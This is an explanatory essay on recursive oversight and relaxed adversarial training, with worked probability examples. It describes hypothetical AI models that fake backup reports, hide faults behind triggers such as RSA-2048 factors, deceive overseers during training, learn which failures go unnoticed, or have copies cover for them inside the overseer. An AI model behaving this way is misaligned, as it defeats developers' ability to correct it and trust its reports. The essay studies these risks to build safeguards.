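# When recursive oversight can guarantee acceptable AI behaviour

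## Acceptable behaviour and overseers built from AI models

Recursive oversight is the use of AI models, often copies of the model being judged, to help people judge what AI models do. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) asked what would justify saying that all of these models, including the judges, behave acceptably. Evan Hubinger wrote the post from research he did at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano, and it draws on Christiano's earlier ideas throughout.

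People want this kind of help because they cannot supervise every task unaided. A person can say whether a model has labelled a photograph correctly, and can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one. But in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe tasks that no single person can perform or even understand well enough to judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting several years to see whether the economy grew would provide a signal, but learning from it would be very slow.

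Models could fill the gap if they are trustworthy. If they aren't, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers at best lose the use of their most capable tools. At worst, they rely on the models anyway and don't notice them sabotaging the work.

### What counts as acceptable

Christiano does not specify which behaviour is acceptable, but sets two conditions that the concept has to meet. First, developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder.

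These requirements are in tension. Developers will only be satisfied if the standard rules out everything they could not live with, so the list of forbidden acts tends to grow. But a long list, or one that draws fine distinctions, is hard to obey while doing useful work, so the need to keep the standard easy to meet tends to shrink it. The hope is that a standard can meet both requirements, because a model can usually stay well clear of irreversible destruction with little loss to its work. A model that maintains servers, for example, needs no fine judgement about how close it may come to wiping the backups. The margin is thinner in some jobs, such as testing networks for security holes, which involves much of what a list for other models would forbid.

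Behaviour is acceptable if it avoids a specified class of intolerable acts. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) contains an earlier version of this idea. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano scores a learning algorithm on two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward assuming no such failure, so that no amount of good driving offsets the accident.

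For example, suppose a company puts a model in charge of its servers and forbids it from deceiving the operators or sabotaging their data.

- The model blames a slow database on a failing disk when the cause is a memory leak, and the engineers lose an afternoon. This is an honest error. It costs reward, and it is acceptable.
- The model declines to touch the database at all. This too is acceptable, and useless. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes the same point about whole safety plans: doing nothing is quite safe and helps nobody. Hence the separate demand for high average reward.
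- The model reports that it made a backup when it knows that it skipped the job. This is unacceptable even if no one ever needs the backup. It is unacceptable because the company put deception on its list; Hubinger's post offers non-deception as one thing developers might want there, along with corrigibility, a model's readiness to let people correct it.
- The model takes the only copy of the customer database for a test copy and deletes it.

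The deletion is an honest mistake, which Hubinger's post counts as acceptable, yet the company may well regard it as something that must not happen even once. Adding "loss of customer data" to the list of bad outcomes would be the natural fix, but a commenter under Christiano's post raised a problem with such lists. If the judge looks only at outcomes, and the environment can do anything, then for every outcome on the list some environment produces it whatever the model does, so no model could pass. Christiano's own criteria avoid the worst of this problem, since he would mark an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations it faced were plausible. By that standard, the verdict on the deletion depends on the information the model had, such as whether the database carried a misleading label.

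Christiano later distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a *benign* failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly; it may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a *malign* failure, the system continues to behave competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Under this distinction the deletion is benign, despite the damage it does. Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He concentrates on malign failures because they systematically push the world towards the system's goals and away from people's. He also thinks malign failures are less likely than benign ones and perhaps avoidable.

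So a guarantee of acceptable behaviour may leave the company exposed to the deletion. To rule that out as well, the company has to forbid careless deletion explicitly, and it then needs a model that is competent in every situation, which is hard to build. Incompetent and malign failures can also be hard to tell apart. Christiano's example is a system that predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is a failure of competence, but a highly competent search will find a strategy that exploits the error, and the result looks malign.

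### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often a model fails on inputs from some distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. A worst-case guarantee covers every input the model could receive, however rare.

A model that fails once in 100,000 requests performs well on average, but over ten million requests it will fail about a hundred times. Those failures are tolerable if each is as minor as a clumsy summary, because developers can correct the model as they go. Good average performance is little reassurance when a single failure does irreversible damage.

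An acceptability guarantee is a justified claim that a model's probability of behaving unacceptably in deployment is below a stated level ε. It is slightly weaker than a strict worst-case guarantee because it tolerates a small chance of failure and can ignore inputs that will almost certainly never arise. But it is much closer to a worst-case guarantee than to an average-case one, because ε has to cover the whole of deployment, including situations nobody foresaw.

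The obvious way to get such a guarantee is to reward acceptable behaviour during training, and Hubinger expects any safe system to include something of the kind. However, the way training works limits what this can achieve. Training scores the model's responses to a sample of inputs and adjusts its parameters to raise the average score. An input outside the sample has no effect on that score. Suppose that a model misbehaves on one input in ten million and is trained on a million. There is then about a 90 per cent chance that the sample contains no input that triggers the fault, in which case nothing in the procedure works to correct it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same criticism of training for average performance in general, which can fail to control the probability of rare events that do serious harm.

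In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two difficulties, telling good actions from bad ones and dealing with high stakes, where a single failure may be too many. An overseer that never makes mistakes but only marks the model's answers in training would still give only an average-case guarantee, because the model can do well throughout training and then fail.

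### Why good behaviour in training may not last

Even the average-case guarantee holds only for the *training distribution*, the mix of inputs on which developers train the model. The *deployment distribution*, the mix it faces in use, is seldom the same. New events occur, users ask for things that the training data lacked, and the model may acquire new powers to act. Researchers call the difference between the two distributions distribution shift. After a shift, the average measured in training no longer bounds the model's behaviour in use.

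How badly a model fails after a shift depends on what it learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things then earn exactly the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them. In new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may go to the doors, or it may navigate expertly to the red objects. The second failure is malign in Christiano's sense, and not just clumsy, because the agent's skill has carried over to the new setting but its objective has not.

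The same paper separates two problems. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the developers intend and the objective they train on. *Inner alignment* is the match between that training objective and the objective the trained model itself pursues, if it pursues one. Rewarding acceptable behaviour addresses only outer alignment, even if the definition of acceptability is flawless. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which they treat as a training process that selects organisms for passing on their genes. It produced people, who plan for ends of their own and sometimes choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy is evocative but would not survive close scrutiny. It still shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce something that aims at another.

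A more troubling possibility is deception. A model might learn what its developers are training for and behave well to get through training unmodified, while keeping a different objective. Its record in training would then be excellent, but the developers could infer very little from it about what the model will do afterwards.

All of this concerns models that search or plan internally towards an objective. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces such models were very poorly understood. The argument shows that a model with a bad objective can still score well in training, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

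### Building a strong judge from weaker parts

If scoring a model's outputs is not enough, an overseer has to examine the model more closely. If the model is capable, the overseer must be stronger than an unaided person. Amplification and debate are the main proposals for building such an overseer.

In amplification, a person answers a question with access to a model M. Hubinger's 2020 overview calls this procedure Amp(M). Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in implementing a hundred-page design document. The person need not read the whole document. She might ask one copy of M which components everything else relies on, ask other copies what happens if each of those components fails, and then weigh their answers. Amp(M) is a better judge than M as long as a person and several copies can do together what one copy cannot do alone.

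Developers can then repeat the step. They train M to predict Amp(M)'s answers, which makes M a better assistant in the next Amp(M). At first, M answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. M learns the easy answers first. The person can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and M learns those answers in turn. With unlimited training, the process would tend towards an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

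Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. M learned nearly as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. They also note that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from the human. So M may have learned something else even if every step inside Amp(M) is sensible.

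Debate relies on two models opposing each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which both models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model said the most useful true thing, and that model wins while the other loses.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16, and the judge can only add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime. The true answer is six. A debater who claims seven has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. The opponent challenges the upper half. The debater must then divide those three, and claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent challenges the second claim. After two more rounds, the debater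 is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so twenty rounds would settle a dispute about the primes below a million, and the judge would still test only one number.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. In their own small experiment, two agents chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a weak image classifier. With six pixels shown, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that opposed agents can make a weak judge more accurate, but in a task where neither agent could fake a pixel. The prime-counting example also favours debate, because the opponent can always work out which half contains the lie. In an ordinary argument, an opponent may know that something is wrong without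 being able to find where.

In amplification, separate copies of the model answer the subquestions with no position to defend, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater committed to one side. Hubinger's 2019 post uses Amp(M) to mean amplification, debate or anything in between, though he mostly has in mind a person consulting the model.

In every version, the overseer is built partly from M. If M has acquired an objective of its own, so have the copies that advise the person in Amp(M), and they may have reason to cover for M. Hubinger therefore separates two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer acceptable when it is built from a model that may not be. The oversight problem is how an acceptable overseer can turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one. He breaks the oversight problem down into four conditions, which concern whether the overseer's probabilities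 are accurate and whether a search with reasonable resources can find what it needs to find. The two problems are separate because even a perfectly honest Amp(M) could examine a dangerous model and fail to detect the danger.

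## How far testing alone can guarantee acceptable behaviour

Suppose developers cannot look inside a model and can only run it and judge what it does each time. If it has behaved acceptably a million times, how likely is it to behave unacceptably once people rely on it? *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* answers this under two generous assumptions, that each step is independent of the others and that the steps in training and deployment come from the same distribution. Together, these assumptions are called "iid", for independent and identically distributed.

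### The chance of failure after a clean record

Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step. Because p is unknown, Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. The model then behaves acceptably in all n training steps and is deployed for m more.

For a fixed p, the chance of n acceptable steps in a row is p^n. The average of p^n over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n+1). By the same reasoning, the chance that all n+m steps are acceptable is 1/(m+n+1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that deployment goes well given that training did, which is (n+1)/(m+n+1). The rest is the chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment:

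m/(m+n+1)

After a million clean training steps, a model has about a 1% chance of a failure over 10,000 steps of deployment, about 50% over a million, and about 99% over a hundred million. To keep the chance of a failure over m steps of deployment below ε, developers need roughly m/ε clean training steps. If the company from the earlier example will let its model take 10,000 risky decisions and tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, it needs about ten billion clean trials first.

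Even this is slightly optimistic, because the formula treats p as fixed. Training changes the model, so strictly n should count only trials of the finished model.

Hubinger argues that continuing to train the model after release does not solve the problem, because the deployed model will still face some decisions where a failure is irreversible. Hubinger distinguishes n from m by whether an unacceptable act can be undone, so m need only include requests where lasting harm is possible, but it can still be large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in deployment. If one query in a thousand gave a model the chance to do lasting harm, a billion queries would contain a million such chances. After 1,000 clean tests, the formula puts the probability of at least one failure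 among that million at 99.9%.

### How much depends on the prior

The uniform prior, which Hubinger calls conservative, is pessimistic. Under it, the chance before testing that the model fails less than once in a million steps is only one in a million. A more hopeful developer might assign a 50% chance to the model never failing and spread the other 50% evenly over all values of p. After a million clean steps, she would put the chance of any failure in the next hundred million steps at about one in a million, compared with 99% under the uniform prior.

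But a colleague might give even odds between a model that never fails and one that fails once in ten million steps. After the same million clean steps, he would still put the chance that it is the fallible one at nearly a half. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. A million clean trials make common faults very unlikely, but they barely distinguish a perfect model from one whose faults are much rarer than one in a million, so any confidence about those rarer faults has to come from something other than the trials.

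The calculation can also be done without a prior. For any fixed p, the chance that a model passes n tests and then fails at least once in m further steps is p^n(1−p^m). This chance is largest when p^m = n/(m+n), which makes the chance of failure in deployment m/(m+n), almost the same as before. Hubinger also obtains m/(m+n). With a million tests, the chance of passing them all and then failing is at most 0.37% for 10,000 deployment steps, 25% for a million and 95% for a hundred million. These limits hold whatever the model's failure rate, but they describe the testing procedure before anyone runs it, not how much a developer should trust a model that has just passed.

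### When one failure does no lasting harm

The company may be able to arrange its work so that it can survive a single failure. For example, if it keeps several copies of the customer database, it loses the data permanently only if the model destroys all of them.

Let ε now be the level that the formula gives for a single failure, and suppose that lasting harm takes k failures. When ε is small, the failure rate at each step is about ε/m, so the chance that k particular steps all fail is (ε/m)^k. A run of k failures can start at about m places, so the chance of k in a row is roughly m(ε/m)^k, or ε^k/m^(k−1). If the failures don't have to be consecutive, they can occur in far more ways, and under the uniform prior the chance is very nearly ε^k. Hubinger found both patterns by numerical search and describes them as highly approximate. His closer fit for three failures in a row is about 25 times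 the simple formula, which matters little when the formula divides by m².

The figures below come from direct calculation under the uniform prior, for a model with a million clean training steps.

| Deployment steps | At least one failure | At least two failures | Two failures in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 in 5,000 |

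Spare copies help a great deal in a short deployment. In a long one, they help only if the failures have to come close together, because a model that runs for long enough will eventually make two separate mistakes. The shorthand formula is also inaccurate for long deployments, because ε cannot rise above 1 however many failures occur, so it stops reflecting how frequent they are. For two failures in a row over a hundred million steps, the formula gives about 1 in 100 million, while the direct answer is 1 in 5,000.

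This gain depends entirely on the deletions being independent. If the model deletes one copy through a random slip, it is unlikely to delete the next. But if it has mistaken the live servers for test servers, it will delete every copy for the same reason, and the chance of losing them all is close to the chance of losing one. A malign model is worse still, because everything it does serves a single objective. Extra copies therefore protect the company well against random slips but poorly against the failures Christiano worries about most. They help more if someone notices the first deletion and stops the model before the second.

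### Learning more from each test

The counting formula uses only whether the model passed, but a test can provide more information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that produces a refusal today may produce something harmful on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful output for each query, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. For example, they use the growth between the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% of a thousand queries to estimate the probability for the worst query in a hundred thousand. They transform the ten highest results and fit a straight line to them, because extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that the transformed trend should be linear.

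One study tested a forecasting method on four Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 test queries, it forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is to anyone deciding whether to release it. The method can warn developers of a growing risk before any failure occurs, but it is far from a guarantee, partly because ten of the test queries are little evidence about the most extreme results.

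*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success on 7,725 paraphrased queries from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Estimates from 30% of the queries reliably forecast the worst risk in the remaining 70%. But the split was random, so the two groups were alike by design. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from one distribution, and they list a difference between the two as a separate reason why tests miss failures. Both methods therefore ease the problem of scale but still depend on the assumption of identical distributions.

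### Where the assumptions fail

Hubinger describes several hard cases that any scheme for guaranteeing acceptable behaviour has to handle. The mildest is a model that fails at random with some low probability, whatever the input. This case meets all of the formula's assumptions, so the only difficulty is running enough tests. It takes about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

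The problem is harder if failures are more likely on the inputs that matter most, such as the rare occasions when the model handles the only copy of something. The formula can still give the right probability of a failure, but the average failure then does more damage than it would if failures were equally likely on all inputs.

Other models fail only under a particular condition. Christiano's example is a model that behaves acceptably unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody has found these primes, but anyone given them could check them by multiplying. The model will pass every test, because no tester can write the input that would make it fail. Someone may still publish the primes one day, and the model may then read them and fail.

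Here the assumption that testing and deployment have identical distributions is completely false. The probability of failure is zero in testing and perhaps substantial in deployment, so increasing n does not help. Testers could not trigger the fault even if they knew how the model works, because they would still have to factor the number. Christiano proposes letting them describe the input instead of producing it.

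The example is contrived, but the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. If the condition is that the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, testers cannot even tell whether such an input exists. Dates are a more ordinary case. A tester can type "2030" today but cannot supply the events, documents and users of 2030. This limitation can matter even when no deception is involved, as it does with ordinary date bugs in software.

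*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) formalises this problem. Suppose that a condition holds for a share a of test inputs and a much larger share b of deployment inputs. One model is always safe, while another is unsafe when the condition holds and otherwise produces the same outputs. If none of the n test inputs meets the condition, the tester sees identical results and must give both models the same risk estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that the worst-case expected error of any such estimate is at least (bL/4)(1−a)^n, where L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that do not.

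One of his illustrations is a self-driving car in snow. Suppose each test drive has a one-in-a-million chance of snow, the maker runs 100,000 test drives, and the buyer meets snow on nine trips in ten. If the unsafe car always fails in snow and never otherwise, the estimate of its risk can be wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average, however the maker analyses the results.

The maker could test the car in snow. Srivastava's result is much weaker for testers who choose their own inputs, because the guaranteed error is at most aL/4, which is tiny when a is tiny. To recover a large gap, he needs an assumption from cryptography that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, of which RSA-2048 is one example. Srivastava claims in his abstract that no evaluator who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk of such models. That is too broad for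 cases like snow, because testers can deal with a rare condition if they think of it and can create it.

### Models that change after testing

A model may also be acceptable only because it has not yet worked something out. Suppose the company asks its model to keep storage costs down. The model has never considered that deleting the backups would be cheapest, so it behaves well in every test and has no hidden plan for an inspector to discover. When it gets more time to think, or a document listing what each backup costs, it realises that deleting them would save the most money and does so.

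Hubinger and colleagues call this *suboptimality alignment*, meaning that the model looks aligned because of some defect in its reasoning. It breaks the assumption that p stays the same. It can also break independence, because a model that remembers the plan may use it at every later step. An overseer therefore has to consider both what the model does now and what it would do in situations it might later face. This is harder if other AI systems are looking for situations that would make the model behave unacceptably.

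Search and learning inside the model cause a related problem. Suppose a model trains a new intrusion detector for every network it protects. Even if tests show that the model is honest and that all its detectors so far have worked properly, they do not show that its next detector will be acceptable, because that detector did not exist during the tests. Hubinger describes the missing step as "forwarding" the guarantee from the training process to whatever the model's own learning produces. He points out that a model's search can yield something unsafe even when its objective is right.

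The formula can still hold in both cases if testers define a step broadly enough. A step could include the time the model has to think, everything it has remembered, and the whole process of training and running a detector. If all of that has the same distribution in testing and deployment, p is constant again. But the assumption is then much harder to meet. For example, a model that works for months and accumulates knowledge would need many test runs that each last for months.

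In Hubinger's remaining case, a model might guide its behaviour by its own learned version of the standard of acceptability, which agrees with the overseer's on every tested input but differs elsewhere. In a worse version, the model has learned which failures the overseer would notice. The count of clean steps is then too high, because some of the million passes were failures that nobody recognised. A weak overseer has a similar effect even if the model hasn't learned what it misses. If the overseer recognises only one failure in ten, a million apparent passes provide about as much evidence as 100,000 real ones, and the chance of a failure over 10,000 deployment steps rises from 1% to about 9%.

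### Making deployment resemble training

Because so much depends on identical distributions, developers could try to enforce them. According to Hubinger, this seems to require that there be no detectable difference between training and deployment. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could actually succeed in going rogue. Developers cannot safely let a model fail in such a situation, so their tests have to use situations where the harm is simulated or reversible, and this difference from deployment is hard to remove.

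Hubinger suggests using the model only on inputs that it would rate as likely in training. The company's model would then hand unfamiliar requests to a person. This would make the model less useful, since people often most want help with unfamiliar problems, and the company would still need many more clean trials than risky decisions. The company would also need to know which inputs the model would rate as likely, and it cannot learn that just by counting passed tests.

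## Searching for descriptions of failure, and the conditions for success

Developers can search for failures rather than wait for them to turn up in testing. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers then train the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) propose this method for high-stakes settings.

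The adversary will probably miss some failures, however hard it searches. Christiano gives a hypothetical case in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a second year would find only one more. The model will encounter far more situations in deployment than in any training run, so it will fail in ways the adversary did not find. Some failures are triggered by inputs the adversary cannot produce at all, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

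In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary, Adv, only has to describe a kind of situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, instead of producing a specific input. This description is called a *pseudo-input*, α.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

A pseudo-input is a description that any given input either fits or doesn't. The notation α(x) means that input x fits the description α. For example, "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input, even though nobody can yet write an input that fits it.

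Nobody can run a model on a description, so the overseer has to use its knowledge of how the model works to predict what the model would do. For example, it might discover that one part of the model multiplies pairs of numbers in the input and compares the product with RSA-2048, and that a match changes everything the model does next.

Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. First, it must still be easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on all of them. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

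Allowing more kinds of description helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. An adversary that may only offer complete inputs cannot expose a model that fails only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, because it cannot find those factors. But if it may describe anything, it can offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model can pass that test because the description already assumes the failure. Christiano's scheme therefore has to allow "an input that contains X" while excluding descriptions that assume the bad behaviour.

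It is hard to separate descriptions that include the failure by definition from those that do not. "A message that would persuade the model to destroy the backups" includes it. "A message from the head of operations ordering the model to destroy the backups" does not, but for a sufficiently obedient model, it may cover most of the messages that fit the first description.

### From a yes-or-no penalty to a probability

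*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* formalises Christiano's version, in which the amplified overseer Amp(M) acts as both adversary and judge. Developers ask Amp(M) for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to do something unacceptable, then ask it whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. The penalty L_M is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and training adjusts M to reduce the penalty.

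A yes-or-no penalty depends entirely on excluding unfair descriptions. It also gives a situation that may never arise the same weight as one that arises every day. Hubinger therefore replaces it with a product of two probabilities:

L_M = P_M(α(x)) · P_M(M is unacceptable on x | α(x))

Here x is a random input from deployment, and P_M is the answer Amp(M) gives when asked for a probability. The first factor is the chance that an input fits the description, and the second is the chance that M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits.

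With this penalty, developers no longer need to ban the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The second factor for that description is close to 1, but the first, the chance that such an input ever arrives, is tiny if the model is safe.

The second factor is an unusual kind of probability, because whether M fails on a particular input may depend only on M's parameters. The question is then like whether an unproved theorem is true, and probabilities are not in general well defined for logical statements. Hubinger solves this by asking the overseer to price a bet that pays $1 if the input fits α and M fails on it, and returns the stake if the input does not fit. If the overseer considers 50 cents a fair price, the second factor is 0.5.

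### A worked example

Suppose that the server company's adversary considers two pseudo-inputs. In one, an urgent message that seems to come from the head of operations orders M to skip the night's backup and record it as done. In the other, an operator makes a routine request to free disk space, and the danger is that M will lie about what it deleted. The overseer gives these estimates:

| Pseudo-input | Chance that an input fits | Chance of failure if it fits | Product |
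| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged order | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Disk-space request | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

Disk-space requests are 200 times as common, but the forged order contributes 25 times as much risk. Adv therefore names the forged order, and the penalty is 0.0005. If training then cuts the chance that M obeys such an order from a half to one in 100,000, the risk from forged orders falls to 0.00000001, and the disk-space request becomes the largest known risk in the next round. The cycle continues until Adv can find nothing that would worry the company.

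The adversary also needs training, and Hubinger suggests rewarding it for raising the second factor, the chance of failure given the description. That reward alone would give the adversary more for describing a situation in which M is certain to fail, even if it arises once in a billion inputs, than for describing the forged order. Rewarding the adversary for the whole product avoids this.

These figures are for a single input, while ε covers all of deployment. At a risk of 0.0005 per input, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent inputs is over 99%. If deployment consists of m inputs, the company is guaranteed to stay below ε if the total risk per input is below ε/m.

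Hubinger also gives a version of the penalty for a fixed set of deployment inputs, but its second factor needs correcting. That factor is the probability that the set contains some input for which "if it fits α, then M fails on it" is true. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a single input that doesn't fit α makes the factor 1. The probability that some input both fits α and makes M fail would measure the intended risk.

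### What the penalty teaches the model

Ordinary adversarial training shows the model, M, an input and corrects its response. With a pseudo-input, there may be no concrete input to show, so the training signal is the overseer's estimate of how likely M is to behave unacceptably. That estimate can fall because M has become safer or because its faults have become harder to detect.

A commenter under Hubinger's post raised this worry, arguing that training on the overseer's verdict might in effect train a model to deceive. Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but answered that the verdict only has to be reliable before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the danger is overfitting, in which training exploits accidental errors in the verdict, and he thinks this can be solved. He hoped to use the verdict to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, such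 as *myopia*, roughly a lack of concern for anything beyond the immediate task. His answer depends on timing, because if a model learns to deceive between two inspections, the condition for relying on the verdict no longer holds.

Another commenter pointed out a circularity. The deployment distribution depends partly on the model that the developers release, and the adversary's choices affect that model. If Adv names forged orders and training makes M resistant to them, attackers may stop sending them, which makes forged orders less likely and gives Adv less reason to name them. M's resistance could then decay and the attacks could return. As one remedy, the commenter suggests asking what inputs M would receive if training stopped now and the company released it as it is.

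### Why the largest risk is not the total risk

Hubinger approximates the total probability of unacceptable behaviour by the largest product over all pseudo-inputs. Each product is the probability that an input fits one description and also makes M fail, so it cannot exceed the probability that M fails for any reason. The largest product is therefore a lower bound on the risk, even with a perfect adversary and perfectly accurate estimates.

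The penalty can be far lower than the true risk. Suppose M has 200 ways of failing that never overlap, each with a probability of 0.000005 per input, so that the total risk is 0.001. If each pseudo-input describes only one of them, the penalty is 0.000005, which is 200 times too low. A company that can tolerate a risk of 0.0001 per input would see a figure 20 times below its limit when the true risk was ten times above it. Training away the failure described in Adv's pseudo-input would reduce the total risk by only half a per cent.

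Adv could close the gap with a broader description, such as "any of these 200 situations", but it would first have to find all 200. Alternatively, the overseer could add up the products for every situation that Adv has named. The sum includes the risk in those situations, with some counted twice if they overlap, but leaves out the risk in all others. To get an upper limit on the total risk, the overseer also has to add the probability that an input fits none of the descriptions. If the 200 descriptions together cover 30% of inputs, that limit is 0.701, which is too high to be useful to the company.

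For the approximation to be exact, the pseudo-input with the largest product only has to cover all of M's failures. It may also cover any number of harmless inputs. The post claims that some pseudo-input must pick out precisely the inputs on which M fails, but a reader corrected this with a counterexample. If the only pseudo-input is "any input at all", the approximation is exact, even though that pseudo-input includes every input that M handles well.

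An exact answer is therefore easy to write down. If the description is "any input at all", the first factor is 1 and the second is the total risk. If it is "an input on which M is unacceptable", the two values are swapped. Both descriptions remove the lower-bound problem, but they give the overseer no information to help it work out the total risk. Hubinger accepts this as a limiting case in which estimating the risk is left entirely to P_M.

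He gives two reasons for keeping the adversary anyway. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check, and its success at finding failures provides an additional training signal. The first reason matters more in the server example. A person estimating the server model's total risk may not know where to begin, but if Adv points her to forged orders, she can examine how M decides whose instructions to follow and whether urgency makes it less careful.

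### Two problems and four conditions

Amp(M) supplies the adversary, the judgement of acceptability and both probabilities, so the recursion problem affects every part of the scheme. If M fakes its backups, the copies of M that advise the overseer can protect M by suggesting a harmless pseudo-input or describing the forged order as very unlikely. Even if the copies are honest, the oversight problem remains, because the overseer may be unable to tell from M's workings that M fakes backups.

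Hubinger divides the oversight problem into four conditions, all of which take for granted that Amp(M) is acceptable:

1. If P_M puts a model's probability of behaving unacceptably in deployment below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. If a model's true probability of behaving unacceptably is above ε, some pseudo-input will convince the overseer of this. Such a pseudo-input is a *witness*.
3. It is not too hard for Adv to find a witness.
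4. It is not too hard to find a model for which the overseer is confident that the probability of unacceptable behaviour is below ε. Such a model is *demonstrably acceptable*.

Hubinger explains that the witness only has to stop the overseer from being confident that the model is acceptable. The overseer need not become confident that the model is unacceptable, so the witness's task is easier than it appears from condition 2.

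Each condition guards against a different way the scheme can fail. Suppose Adv names the forged order, and the overseer correctly predicts that M would obey half the time. But the overseer believes that such orders make up one in ten million inputs, when they really make up one in a thousand. It then estimates the risk at 0.00000005, which is 10,000 times too low, and the company releases a dangerous model. The adversary succeeded, and the overseer's only mistake was about the world outside the model. Condition 1 excludes errors of this size when they lead to approval.

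Condition 2 matters when the overseer can always find an innocent explanation for a model's bad behaviour. For example, M might fake its backups using a mechanism that also has a legitimate purpose, such as compressing logs. Whatever situation Adv describes, the overseer examines the mechanism, sees the legitimate purpose and concludes that M will behave well. A longer search would not help, because no description would change the overseer's mind.

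In other cases a witness exists but is too hard to find by exhaustive search. Suppose M misbehaves only under one combination of 100 yes-or-no facts about the network. The overseer would recognise the danger at once if shown the combination, but there are about 10^30 possibilities, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Adv has to use some clue inside the model to narrow the search, and condition 3 requires that it can do so.

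An extremely suspicious overseer shows why condition 4 is needed. Suppose the company sets ε at one in a million, and the overseer gives every model at least a 1% chance of behaving unacceptably. This overseer satisfies the first three conditions. It never wrongly approves a model, and Adv hardly has to search, because any description leaves the overseer unconvinced that the model is safe. But it also rejects every good model, so the company can never release anything. For this reason, Hubinger regards condition 4 as the most critical.

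### Whether the four conditions are necessary or sufficient

Hubinger says these four conditions seem necessary for this scheme to provide a strong guarantee. They are not necessary for every guarantee. For example, a company that could run ten billion clean trials under the assumptions of the counting formula would have a guarantee for a short deployment without this kind of overseer.

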